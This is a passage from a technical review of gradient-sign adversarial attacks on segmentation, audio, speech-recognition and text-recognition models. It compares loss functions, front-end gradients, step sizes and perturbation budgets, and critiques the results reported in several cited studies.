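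Keeping λ at 0, which ignores the wrong pixels throughout, worked less well. Gu and colleagues explained that pixels the attack has already fooled can become correct again after a few more steps if the loss leaves them out. But the schedule is a fairly weak correction in extreme cases. For two pixels with p = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the contributions are equal when λ = 0.01, which a 100-step attack reaches at its third step. After that, the pixel with p = 0.01 dominates again. For p = 0.7 and p = 0.3, the contributions are equal when λ = 0.3, at step 61, so the schedule mainly helps with pixels whose labels are less certain.

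*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) tests two other remedies. The first, masked cross-entropy, drops every pixel that is currently wrong, which brings back the risk that fooled pixels recover and the attack oscillates. The second replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from certainty in the right label. This loss has an upper limit, and its gradient shrinks to zero as p does. The table compares the size of each loss's derivative with respect to the right label's logit.

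| Probability of the right label | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 while the label is still on top | 0.137 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.003 |

The Jensen–Shannon loss gives the most weight to pixels where the model's prediction is undecided. A pixel whose correct class has probability 0.01 still gets about seven times the weight of one at 0.99, compared with 99 times under cross-entropy. The weight also changes smoothly with the probability, unlike with a mask, where it jumps.

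The choice of loss can greatly affect how far an attack lowers accuracy. Croce and colleagues attacked a normally trained segmentation model that labelled 93.4% of pixels correctly on clean images, giving each attack 300 steps and a budget of 0.5/255. Accuracy fell to 43.0% with SegPGD, 36.7% with the Jensen–Shannon loss and 33.2% with masked cross-entropy. They ran their own losses with an improved rule for step size and budget, which may explain part of the gap. On a model trained to resist attacks, with a budget of 4/255, all three attacks left accuracy between 88.7% and 89.2%, and masked cross-entropy lowered it slightly less than SegPGD did.

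Researchers still disagree about which weighting is best. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) calls the CosPGD scheme the state of the art for pixel-wise prediction, but SegPGD reduced pixel accuracy more than CosPGD did in all 18 comparisons by Croce and colleagues.

The number of steps also matters more than it does for a single label. Gu and colleagues re-tested a published segmentation model trained to resist attacks. The average overlap between its predicted and true regions was 75.9% on clean images, 28.5% after ten steps of PGD, and 10.5% after 100 steps. A ten-step test would therefore have made the model look almost three times as robust as it was.

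The 1 − p argument applies to audio frames exactly as it does to pixels, but the weakness may affect audio attacks to a different degree in practice. An attack on an image has to change 100,000 labels or more, while a ten-second clip has about 1,000 frames, many of which share a label with their neighbours.

### Tests on frame-by-frame labels in sound

In *Push-Pull*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) attacked TalkNet, a model that uses a person's face and the soundtrack to predict whether that person is speaking in each video frame. They ran BIM, its momentum variant and PGD on the average cross-entropy over frames, without any reweighting. In most experiments they used the model's full training loss, which adds 0.4 times the losses of two auxiliary outputs, one based on sound and one on video. An attacker can add such a term for each output and still get one gradient.

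The experiment used 450 samples that TalkNet labelled correctly and measured mean average precision, a score for how well the model ranks speech above non-speech. With PGD and a budget of 0.0005 for sound and 0.5 for video, the score fell from 100% to 65.2%. It fell to 77% when only the video was perturbed and to 99% when only the sound was. The 99% figure is weak evidence that frame-level audio models are robust, because TalkNet could still rely on the unaltered video and the audio budget was very small.

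Other attackers want to change some frames and leave the rest alone. Su, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, attacked sound event detectors that can mark several overlapping sounds in the same frame. Their attack might delete a door opening from three seconds of the output, or insert a barking dog. It perturbs only the part of the recording where the edit belongs. That alone doesn't protect the other frames, because the detector uses context, so a change at one moment can alter labels at another. The total loss therefore has two parts:

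J = J_change + w · J_keep.

J_change is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the labels the attacker wants in the chosen region. J_keep is the cross-entropy between the new output and the model's original output everywhere else, even where that output was wrong. The attack reduces J, and w sets how strongly it protects the other labels. Su and colleagues used w = 10 for an older detector, CRNN, and w = 50 for a newer one, ATST-SED.

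They measured the share of intended changes that the attack made, the share of other labels that it changed by accident, and "edit precision", the share of all labels that ended up as the attacker wanted. The table gives their results on ATST-SED, along with a row calculated for an attack that leaves the recording unchanged.

| Attack | Intended changes made | Unintended changes | Edit precision | SNR |
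|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's, on the whole clip | 99.1% | 3.6% | 96.5% | 9.3 dB |
| FAAG, a faster attack on part of the clip | 50.9% | 0.5% | 98.0% | 13.6 dB |
| Su and colleagues' | 91.8% | 0.7% | 99.1% | 13.6 dB |
| No attack (calculated) | 0% | 0% | about 97% | – |

The last row shows why edit precision is a poor summary. The other figures imply that the chosen region made up only about 3% of the labels, so changing nothing would score about 97%, higher than an attack that makes nearly every intended change. On CRNN the region was about 2% of the labels, so changing nothing would score about 98%, above the 94.6% of Su and colleagues' own attack. The separate rates for intended changes made and other labels disturbed are more informative. On ATST-SED, the loss with the extra term made most of the intended changes and disturbed about a fifth as many other labels as Carlini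 and Wagner's attack. On CRNN the trade-off was less favourable, with 81.8% of the intended changes made and 5.2% of the other labels disturbed, compared with 91.3% and 12.2%.

It is unclear whether these are I-FGSM results. The paper's text names I-FGSM, and its update formula and pseudocode use the sign of the gradient, but the experimental settings list the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam divides a running average of each value's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Its first step is practically a sign step, but later steps get smaller for values whose gradient keeps changing sign, whereas a sign step always has the same size.

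There is therefore little published evidence on I-FGSM against frame-by-frame audio labels. One of the two tests used a model that also takes video as input, and the other may have used a different optimiser. The earlier *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019) tested FGSM and two other attacks on models of environmental sounds, but those models classify sounds without locating them in time.

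### Why words need a different treatment

Named-entity recognisers and part-of-speech taggers also give one label per step, so the summed loss works for them in principle. But the sign step changes a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it). The new embedding almost certainly matches no word in the model's dictionary, so nobody could type the altered input.

Papernot and colleagues faced this problem with a classifier of film reviews. Its dictionary had 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. They computed the sign of the gradient at a chosen word, then looked for the dictionary word whose embedding differed from the original word's in the direction closest to that sign. Replacing about nine words in an average review of 71 words fooled the model on all 2,000 training reviews. But the new words didn't have to preserve meaning or grammar. In one example, a negative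 review that began "I wouldn't rent this one" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". A max-norm limit can control the size of a change to a sound, but it doesn't restrict this kind of substitution.

The alternative is to accept the perturbed embeddings and use the test to measure the network's stability, not to simulate an attack someone could carry out. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, use this setting for a defence that proves a text classifier's answer can't change within a given max-norm budget. They distinguish attacks that perturb one time step from attacks that perturb all of them. A model may resist every attack on a single time step and still fail when all steps change together. For example, if the right answer leads by 1 and perturbing any one of five words can reduce the lead by 0.3, no single word can change the answer, but all five together can reduce the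 lead by 1.5. I-FGSM perturbs every time step, so it tests the harder case.

Both these studies classify whole texts, so the case for using sign steps on taggers rests on the general argument about differentiable losses, not on measured results for named-entity or part-of-speech tagging.

### Transcripts without an alignment

The summed loss requires a label for each frame, y₁ to y_T. When these labels are unknown, CTC uses the probability of the whole transcript instead. It multiplies the frame probabilities along each alignment that collapses to the transcript, then adds up the products. The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum.

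Take a recording of two frames, the transcript "a", and a model that can output only the letter a or a blank. It gives the letter a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second. Three alignments collapse to "a":

| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| a | blank | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| blank | a | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |

The total is 0.8, so the loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223. The only other possibility is two blanks, with probability 0.2.

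If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a in the first and second frames, the total is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Its derivative is 1 − p₂ = 0.5 with respect to p₁ and 1 − p₁ = 0.4 with respect to p₂. The total is slightly more sensitive to p₁ because a is less likely in the second frame than in the first. Dividing by −0.8 gives the derivatives of the loss, −0.625 and −0.5. Both are negative, so an untargeted attack lowers the probability of a in both frames.

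Longer recordings have far too many alignments to list. "Cat" can fit into six frames in 84 ways. A three-second recording at DeepSpeech's 50 frames a second, with a 30-letter transcript, has more than 10⁴⁸ alignments. Dynamic programming, which reuses partial sums, gets the exact total without going through them one by one. Backpropagation then carries the gradient through the network to the input, and the I-FGSM update becomes

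xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ L_CTC(f(xₙ), y))},

where f(xₙ) stands for the model's frame probabilities and y is the correct transcript. As before, a targeted attack replaces y with the target and subtracts the step. The same loss can also drive a search for a universal perturbation.

Suppose each frame in the two-frame example has a single input value equal to the logit of a minus the logit of blank. These values start at about 0.405 and 0. With step size α = 0.1 and budget ε = 0.5, both values fall by 0.1 at each step until each has fallen by 0.5.

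| Step | p(a) in frame 1 | p(a) in frame 2 | Probability of "a" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

After three steps the loss has risen by over 40%, but the transcript hasn't changed. After five steps the transcript depends on the decoder. A greedy decoder picks the most probable label in each frame, which is now blank in both frames, so it outputs nothing. A beam-search decoder keeps several alignments and adds up the probabilities of those that give the same text, so it still outputs "a", with a probability of 0.67. An evaluation should therefore report the error rate with the decoder the system uses, not just the rise in the loss.

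CTC has the same problem with frames that are already wrong. If a transcript has as many characters as there are frames, with no repeated neighbours, only one alignment is correct, and the CTC loss equals the summed cross-entropy. With more frames, the derivative at a label's logit is the label's probability minus its share of the correct alignments' total probability. In the example, the correct alignments have a total probability of 0.8, and those with "a" in the first frame account for 0.6 of it. That is a share of 0.75, so the derivative is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. If nearly every correct alignment needs a letter in a certain frame and the model gives that letter a probability of 0.01, the derivative's magnitude is almost 0.99. Untargeted steps can therefore keep making a ruined word worse while the next word stays intact.

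### Decoders that write one token at a time

Many recognisers have no frame labels at all. An encoder turns the audio into a series of vectors, and a decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a character. For each token, an attention mechanism weighs up which parts of the audio to use, and the decoder also takes into account the tokens it has already written. The natural loss adds up the cross-entropy of the L tokens:

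J = −log p(y₁ | X) − log p(y₂ | y₁, X) − … − log p(y_L | y₁ … y_L₋₁, X).

X stands for the audio features. The formula conditions each token on the preceding *reference* tokens, even if the model would have produced different ones from the perturbed audio. The gradient therefore doesn't account for how one wrong token may cause errors in later tokens, which can help the attacker.

Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, argued that adding up the losses for every token can also weaken a perturbation that would work well on one part of the sentence. They proposed two other losses. The static window adds up the losses for only a few consecutive tokens, so that an error there might spread. The moving window slides along the transcript, computes a gradient at each position, divides it by its L1 norm, adds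 up the results and takes the sign.

Dividing by the norm stops one part of the sentence from deciding every sign. Suppose the gradients from two windows, for two input values, are (80, −20) and (−0.1, 0.9). Their plain sum is (79.9, −19.1), so the second window has no influence on the signs. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm gives (0.8, −0.2) and (−0.1, 0.9). These add up to (0.7, 0.7), so the second value now moves up. MI-FGSM uses the same normalisation, but it adds up gradients from successive steps of the attack instead of from different parts of the output.

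All of these attacks take a single sign step, with ε = 0.3 on spectrogram-type features, so they are versions of FGSM. An attacker could recompute a window loss at every step of I-FGSM, but the experiments don't show how much this would strengthen the attack. Kürzinger and colleagues also used the model's transcript of the clean audio as the reference instead of the true transcript. This avoids label leaking, in which a model learns to predict the correct answer from the pattern of the perturbation.

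They illustrated the losses on two noise-free synthesized sentences. The model transcribed the shorter one as "any gave christina a present and it was beautiful", with one error, "any" for the name Anie. Attacking a static window of three tokens, starting at the fourth, changed this to "any game christian out priasant and it was beautiful". The attack added errors only in the next four words and left the last four unchanged.

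The other sentence was the tongue-twister about Peter Piper. Using a moving window of two tokens that advanced four tokens at a time, the attack changed the first half to "huter reperber picked a pick of piggle pebpers", and the second half ended in "tickle taper state plea piper pick". Nine of the sixteen words were wrong, with errors in both halves.

These examples support the claim that a moving window spreads the damage, but they don't establish which loss is strongest, because there are only two sentences and the researchers adjusted the window settings to each. The reported character error rates are also doubtful. Kürzinger and colleagues report 50.0% for the static window and 54.3% for the moving one, but the printed transcripts differ from the true sentences by only about 22% and 29% of characters. The static window's reported word error rate of 55.6% does match its printed transcript,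 which has five errors in nine words.

The same doubt applies to their comparison with CTC, for which one sign step gave reported CERs of 36.4% on the shorter sentence and 41.3% on the tongue-twister. With hybrid attacks, the CERs fell to 31.8% for the static window and 34.8% for the moving one. The drop may come from how they combined the two attacks. They took the sign of each gradient first and then averaged the two perturbations, so any value on which the signs disagreed didn't change. Adding the losses before taking the sign would have used the full budget on every value.

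A larger test gives stronger evidence that the moving window works. On the test set of TEDlium v2, a collection of recorded talks, it raised the baseline recogniser's WER from 22.8% to 89.1%. The wrong transcripts were roughly the right length, and most errors were substitutions. Kürzinger and colleagues rarely saw missing passages or loops of repeated words, the usual signs that an attention decoder has lost alignment with the audio. They then used the same perturbations in training.

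### Aiming at a particular sequence

A targeted attack on a classifier has to change one label, but on a sequence it has to produce the right number of labels and get every one correct. If an attack had a 98% chance of getting each character of a 20-character target right, independently of the others, it would get the whole target right only 67% of the time.

In a targeted attack, the weighting that hampers untargeted attacks is helpful. The loss falls as the target becomes more likely, so the derivative has size 1 − p for the *target* label, and frames that haven't yet reached the target count the most. However, Carlini and Wagner pointed out that if the target is "ABCD" and the model already outputs "ABCX", reducing the CTC loss will also make the A more A-like, even though only the X needs to change.

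Their remedy keeps the alignment found by a successful CTC attack, then switches to a loss that is zero in every frame where the target label already scores higher than the others. Each frame also gets its own weight, since some characters are harder to produce. This lowered the average perturbation from −31 dB to −38 dB relative to the speech, but the result only worked reliably against a greedy decoder. They used Adam rather than sign steps. Longer targets were harder to reach, with each extra character adding about 0.1 dB of distortion, while longer original phrases seemed to make the attack easier.

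Liu, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, combined a targeted CTC loss with repeated sign steps, but did not clip the perturbation to a fixed budget. They found that correcting the last three characters took most of the attack time: 7.5% to go from three wrong characters to two, 15.4% from two to one, and 32.2% from one to none. Their method compares the current transcript with the target, finds the stretches of audio that correspond to the remaining errors, and multiplies the perturbation there by a factor greater than 1.

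This is the nearest audio counterpart to the pixel weights in SegPGD, but it weights the perturbation instead of the loss. If an input value influences only one frame, doubling that frame's loss doesn't change the sign of the gradient, so the sign step stays the same. Doubling the perturbation moves the value twice as far. Once the target appears, the attack shrinks the step size to avoid overshooting. Liu and colleagues report 251 seconds per example, compared with about an hour for Carlini and Wagner's attack. They also perturbed only 75% of the samples, so the weighting may not account for the whole speedup.

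Recognising text in images poses the same problem as recognising speech, because the input is a strip of pixels, the output is a string of characters, and many text-recognition models are trained with CTC. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source text-recognition program. They rendered 120 words in 16 fonts and tried to make Tesseract read each word as its opposite, such as "fire" for "hire". They succeeded for 79% to 97% of the words, depending on the font. They also changed single words inside whole documents, so that Tesseract read a text about increasing troop numbers as one about decreasing them.

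Song and Shmatikov warned that whether a perturbation works may depend on the surrounding text. Pixel changes to "in" that turn "include" into "exclude" may fail to turn "internally" into "externally", because a recurrent network's internal features depend on the neighbouring letters. Pasting separately made adversarial letters into a line of text didn't work. The attacker therefore has to compute the gradient on the whole line or, in speech, on the whole utterance.

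An attack on a sequence can also change its length. Yuan, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, distinguish three kinds of edit: inserting a label ("coat" to "coats"), substituting one ("coat" to "cost") and deleting one ("coat" to "cot"). Only substitution has a counterpart in ordinary classification. They tested each kind on 100 images of handwritten digit strings. They also tried inserting a repeated digit, as in 24500 to 245500, which is a special case because CTC merges neighbouring copies unless a blank separates them.

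In most of these images, the alignment changed only near the edited position. It usually settled within 100 steps, and the attack used the remaining steps to shrink the perturbation. This fits the context effect that Song and Shmatikov described, since the changes can stay local even if their success depends on the surrounding context.

On three collections of photographed words, Yuan and colleagues reached their targets in at least 99.96% of cases. However, every target word was as long as the original, so this result is weak evidence of how well the attack handles insertions and deletions. Both text-image studies used Adam and a penalty on the size of the perturbation. I-FGSM has no such penalty, so once the alignment has settled, further sign steps make the target more probable but don't make the perturbation smaller.

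## Is the perturbation added to the waveform or to the features?

When a model has a front end, the "input values" in the I-FGSM formula can be either the waveform samples or the features that the network receives. An attacker who perturbs the features can run image-attack code on a spectrogram unchanged, but there may be no sound that produces the perturbed features. Perturbing the samples always produces a playable recording, but the attacker has to backpropagate the gradient through the front end.

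### Spectrograms that match no sound

Each waveform sample belongs to several overlapping frames, so the columns of a real spectrogram depend on each other. I-FGSM changes each spectrogram value separately, without accounting for this dependence.

How often this produces an impossible spectrogram depends on the front end's settings. *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples* (Kreuk, Adi and colleagues, 2018) attacked features computed from speech with 8,000 samples a second. The front end produced a frame of 65 mel-band features every 4 milliseconds, so one second of sound had 8,000 samples but about 16,000 features. Since 8,000 samples can't produce every combination of 16,000 feature values, almost all perturbed arrays match no sound.

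With 80 bands and a new frame every 160 samples, the front end produces half as many features as there are samples. It discards information, so many sounds share the same features and the attacker has to choose one. Much of the lost information is phase, which describes where each frequency's wave is in its cycle. The Griffin–Lim algorithm estimates the missing phase by converting back and forth between spectrogram and sound, restoring the wanted magnitudes each time. The resulting sound has a spectrogram close to the wanted one, but usually not equal to it.

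In *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) perturbed the spectrogram and corrected it after each gradient step. They set negative magnitudes to zero, attached the phase of the original recording, converted the result to sound and computed that sound's spectrogram. Each step therefore started from a spectrogram that a real sound could produce. With no effective limit on the perturbation's size, the attack cut one network's accuracy on Latin music genres from 63% to 3%.

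Their steps were proportional to the gradient, and they limited the L2 norm. The same correction could follow a sign step, but it might push some features past a max-norm budget. Clipping those features would then make the spectrogram invalid again.

### What survives the conversion to sound

*Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* tests attacks that perturb a spectrogram and convert it back to audio only at the end. The researchers used 1,000 music clips of 30 seconds each, evenly divided among ten genres. They trained one network on spectrograms and another on raw waveforms. They then ran FGSM and BIM against the spectrogram network, rebuilt the audio using the original phase, and fed it to the waveform network. The table shows accuracy on whole clips, each classified by a majority vote over shorter segments.

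| Network and input | No attack | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram network, perturbed spectrograms | 75.8% | 17.4% | 11.6% |
| Waveform network, sound rebuilt from them | 78.5% | 28.0% | 33.9% |

Rebuilding the sound did no harm by itself, because the waveform network scored 77.7% on the original recordings. BIM did more damage than FGSM to the network used to compute the perturbations, but less to the waveform network. As with the printed photographs, perturbation size may partly explain this, since the FGSM perturbation was nearly twice as large in the rebuilt sound.

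The experiment also changed both the form of the input and the network at once. The paper doesn't report testing the rebuilt sound on the spectrogram network, which would have shown how much of the attack the conversion itself destroyed. It also doesn't test sound rebuilt from mel spectrograms, because the estimated phase made that sound very noisy even without an attack.

Kreuk and colleagues' study leaves a similar gap. They used single-step FGSM against a network that decides whether a test recording comes from the same speaker as a set of reference recordings. They perturbed only the test recording, with ε between 0.2 and 0.3 on the features. Accuracy fell sharply on two speech collections, YOHO and NTIMIT:

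| Collection and features | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| YOHO, mel spectrum | 85.5% | 37.5% |
| YOHO, MFCC | 87.5% | 25.8% |
| NTIMIT, mel spectrum | 84.3% | 24.4% |
| NTIMIT, MFCC | 82.1% | 10.2% |

However, these figures come from perturbed features that were fed straight into the network without being converted to audio. Kreuk and colleagues converted the features to audio with Griffin–Lim for two further tests, where the drops were much smaller. In one, perturbations computed on a mel-spectrum model lowered the accuracy of an MFCC model from 81% to 62.3%. In the other, the second model was also trained on a different speech dataset, and its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 58.9%. Both tests used a second model, so we can't tell whether the conversion or the change of model weakened the attack.

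*WaveGuard* (2021) defends against attacks by converting incoming audio to a mel spectrogram and back, which can disrupt a perturbation. An attacker who knows about the defence can include both conversions in the gradient calculation, but in the *WaveGuard* experiments such attacks could not easily get past it without adding clearly audible noise.

Attacks on features are still useful for testing the network on its own. If no feature array within a budget fools it, no sound whose features stay within that budget can fool it either. But even a tiny change to the waveform can exceed that budget, because it can change some features a lot.

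### The gradient through the front end

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner differentiated through the whole front end of DeepSpeech. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) reused their code for untargeted FGSM and PGD attacks on the same recogniser. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, in *Did you hear that?* (2018), wrote that the spectrogram and MFCC stages were not differentiable. They therefore used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's outputs, instead of gradients.

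Every stage of a standard front end has a derivative almost everywhere. *HASP* (2018) writes the front end as nested functions, one inside the next, which is the form that the chain rule needs. For log-mel features, the stages are as follows:

| Stage | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Cut the samples into frames and multiply by a window that fades out at the edges | Multiply by the window again, then add up the results for each sample over all its frames |
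| Fourier transform | Compute two weighted sums of the frame's samples, a and b, for each frequency | Send the gradients of a and b back to the samples with the same weights |
| Squared magnitude | P = a² + b² | Multiply by 2a and 2b |
| Mel filters | Add up P over the frequencies in a band, with weights, to get the energy E | Multiply by the same weights and add up over the bands that contain the frequency |
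| Logarithm | F = ln E | Divide by E |
| Network | Compute the loss from all the features F | Ordinary backpropagation |

The backward calculation starts in the bottom row and works up. MFCCs need one more stage after the logarithm, the discrete cosine transform. The transform is another set of weighted sums, so the gradient passes back through it with the same weights.

Framing puts each audio sample in several overlapping frames. An attack on the waveform can move a sample in only one direction, even if this lowers the loss through some of those frames, whereas an attack on features could change each frame in the direction that most increases the loss. In Kreuk and colleagues' set-up, which uses 64-millisecond frames, each sample belongs to 16 frames.

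### Near-silent bands

The logarithm can make the gradient very large. Suppose a band contains a single frequency with amplitude s, so that E = s² and F = ln s². The derivative of F with respect to s is 2/s, which is 20 at s = 0.1, 2,000 at s = 0.001 and 200,000 at s = 0.00001.

At s = 0 the derivative is undefined. Software following the table would divide by zero at the logarithm and then multiply by zero at the squared magnitude, which gives an invalid number (NaN). Depending on the software, the sign of NaN is either zero or NaN, and a NaN sign can make the whole recording invalid at the next step.

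The usual precaution is to add a small constant c before taking the logarithm. The derivative becomes 2s/(s² + c), which is zero at s = 0 and never exceeds 1/√c, or 100,000 for c = 10⁻¹⁰. But if a sample and all the others in its frames are exactly zero, its gradient is also zero, so I-FGSM never moves it. A random start solves this by making the samples non-zero before the first step.

Taking the sign removes the difference between a gradient of 20 and one of 200,000, since both move the sample by α. However, the attack takes the sign after adding the contributions from different bands. If a band with amplitude 0.1 pushes a sample up with strength 20 and a band with amplitude 0.001 pushes it down with strength 2,000, the sample goes down. Near-silent bands can therefore determine the direction.

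The large derivative is also accurate only for very small changes in s. Changing s from 0.001 to −0.001 leaves the energy, and therefore F, unchanged, but the linear approximation predicts that F will fall by 4. Carlini and Wagner blamed the front end's nonlinearity and the recurrent layers for the failure of single-step targeted attacks.

Gradients can also explode for other reasons. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked four models that remove background noise from speech. In one model, the norm of the waveform gradient often reached 10³⁰ or more, and the attack became numerically unstable. Each step was proportional to the gradient, so a very large gradient produced a very large step. Using only the gradient's sign would keep each step finite, but the signs of such an unstable gradient may not point in a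 useful direction.

### What the sign does to the sound

Every sample with a non-zero gradient moves by α, in pauses as well as in speech. Suppose the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.1, the background hiss in the pauses has an amplitude of 0.001, and the attack moves every sample by 0.002. The perturbation is then 50 times smaller than the speech but twice as large as the hiss, so a listener is most likely to notice it between words.

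Taking the sign of the gradient also spreads the perturbation over many frequencies. When the sign changes irregularly from sample to sample, the perturbation resembles white noise, which has the same energy at every frequency. Taking the sign adds new frequencies even when the gradient is regular. If the gradient is a pure tone at 1,000 Hz, its sign is a square wave that jumps between −1 and 1. At 16,000 samples a second, nearly a fifth of that wave's energy lies at 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 Hz, where the gradient had none.

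A step proportional to the gradient would keep the pure tone at 1,000 Hz and would barely move samples that hardly affect the loss. For four samples with gradient (0.8, −0.6, 0.01, −0.02), a sign step with α = 0.001 is (0.001, −0.001, 0.001, −0.001). A proportional step with the same L2 norm is about (0.0016, −0.0012, 0.00002, −0.00004). Because it changes mostly the first two samples, the increase in loss predicted by the linear approximation is about 40% larger than for the sign step.

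Proportional steps may still put most of the perturbation in the pauses, because the logarithm can give the quietest frames the largest gradients. Schwarzer and colleagues dealt with this by limiting the perturbation separately at each time and frequency, according to how much the original sound could hide. They also tried the fast gradient sign method and found that it worked less well, but they don't give figures for the difference.

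A simpler remedy is to multiply the sign by a mask that is 1 during speech and 0 in pauses. *SirenAttack* (2019) and *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) both restrict their perturbations in this way, using voice activity detection, which finds the speech in a recording. In an I-FGSM attack, the mask would make the pauses cleaner but leave the attacker fewer samples to change.

### Clipping, rounding and length

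Very loud recordings have many samples near the file format's limits, so clipping leaves the attacker less room than the full ±ε. On the 16-bit scale with ε = 131, a sample with a clean value of 32,700 can fall by 131 but rise by only 67.

Rounding to whole numbers should come after the last iteration. If α is 0.4 of an integer step and the attack rounds after every iteration, each sample returns to its starting value. If it rounds only at the end, five iterations in the same direction add up to 2 integer steps. Rounding can also push a change past ε, as when 2.6 becomes 3, so it helps to choose a whole number for ε. Alzantot and colleagues avoided fractions by changing only the eight lowest bits of each 16-bit sample, which limits the change to 255 integer steps.

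Recordings also differ in length, and many networks take inputs of a fixed size or process several recordings together, so software usually pads the shorter ones with zeros at the end. If the model's front end doesn't ignore this padding, the added zeros can have non-zero gradients, and the attack will then add noise after the real recording has ended. Setting the gradient to zero beyond the recording's true length prevents this.

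Long recordings pose a different problem if the model cuts them into overlapping segments. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* attacked the spectrogram of each five-second segment separately, with a new segment starting every 1.25 seconds. The same moment of music can therefore receive up to four different perturbations, and no single version of the track could contain them all. An attack on the whole waveform would add up the gradients from all the segments before taking the sign.

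### A test on raw waveforms

*Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2018) attacks networks that take raw audio samples, which avoids both reconstruction and a fixed front end. The networks predict a speaker's gender, whether speech is angry or sad, or which of four people is speaking. The recordings came from IEMOCAP, which contains 10,039 utterances by ten speakers. Gong and Poellabauer padded or cut each utterance to six seconds, or 96,000 samples. The average utterance lasted 4.46 seconds, so padding made up roughly a quarter of a typical input, and the paper describes no step to keep the perturbation out of the padding.

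Gong and Poellabauer first considered a recurrent network, WaveRNN, but found that the gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 samples because it shrinks as it passes back through the many recurrent steps. A sign step would still move these samples by the full amount unless their gradients were exactly zero, so the attack would add almost four seconds of noise with little effect on the loss. They therefore computed the gradients on WaveCNN, which has the same early layers but replaces the recurrent ones with convolutional layers.

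They applied the FGSM step twice and called this basic iterative FGSM. They don't mention clipping to a budget, so a sample that moved in the same direction both times could change by 2ε. Their sample values ranged from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.02 corresponds to 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives the error rates before and after the attack.

| Task | ε | WaveCNN | WaveRNN | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
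| Gender | 0.02 | 12% → 25% | 12% → 31% | 50% |
| Angry or sad | 0.015 | 15% → 42.5% | 16% → 48% | 50% |
| One of four speakers | 0.032 | 29% → 44% | 31% → 62% | 75% |

The attack did more damage to WaveRNN than to WaveCNN, although the gradients came from WaveCNN. This may be because WaveRNN is more sensitive to noise of any kind. Gong and Poellabauer played white noise of the same level to listeners but do not report testing it on the networks, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the perturbation's direction and how much from its size.

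They also measured how much the feature route distorts speech by converting it to MFCCs and back without any attack. This distorted the sound as much as their own attack would at ε = 0.101, about five times the ε in their gender test. Ten listeners each judged five examples of each kind of sound. The listeners rated every adversarial example (at ε = 0.02) as natural speech, but only 6% of the examples rebuilt from MFCCs.

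This is a strong argument against attacking MFCCs when the recording should sound natural, but it doesn't apply to all features. In the music experiment, rebuilding the audio from an unperturbed spectrogram and its original phase changed the sound by less than one part in 30,000.

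## How are the step size, the number of steps and the budget chosen?

The budget ε limits the size of the perturbation, while the step size α and the number of steps N determine how thoroughly I-FGSM searches within that limit. Researchers often choose all three by rule of thumb, and a bad choice can make a model look much more robust than it is.

### Reaching the edge of the budget

Each step moves an input value by α, so N steps move it by at most Nα. The attack can use the full budget only if

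Nα ≥ ε.

If the number of steps N times the step size α is less than ε, the real budget is Nα, whatever ε the researchers report. For example, with ε = 30, α = 1 and ten steps, no value can change by more than 10.

If N steps of size α add up to exactly the budget ε, a value that starts at zero reaches the edge only if every step goes the right way. Each wrong step needs another step to undo it, so a value whose first k steps go the wrong way and the rest go the right way can still reach the edge as long as k is at most (N − ε/α)/2. If Nα is more than 3ε, k can be as large as N − 2ε/α, because clipping stops the value at −ε and 2ε/α steps in the right direction then take it to the other edge. With random starts, Nα should be at least 2ε, because a value that happens to start at −ε must travel 2ε to reach the other edge.

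The ratio Nα/ε has no units, so it can be compared across images and sound. For Kurakin and colleagues it was 1.25 at ε = 16. For larger budgets, their rule adds only four steps to the minimum needed to reach ε, so the ratio falls to 1.13 at ε = 32 and 1.03 at ε = 128. At these two budgets, a pixel can take at most two steps in the wrong direction, out of 36 and 132 respectively, and still change by the full ε. This may be one reason their basic iterative method stopped improving at large budgets.

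Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, used a ratio of exactly 1, with ten steps of ε/10 and no random start. The inputs were images of gold-price charts, and the budgets were at most 2/255 of the pixel range. Ma also tried several random starts at the largest budget and found no material difference, perhaps because the loss is almost linear over such short distances. If so, the gradient's signs hardly change, few steps go in the wrong direction, and a ratio of 1 is enough.

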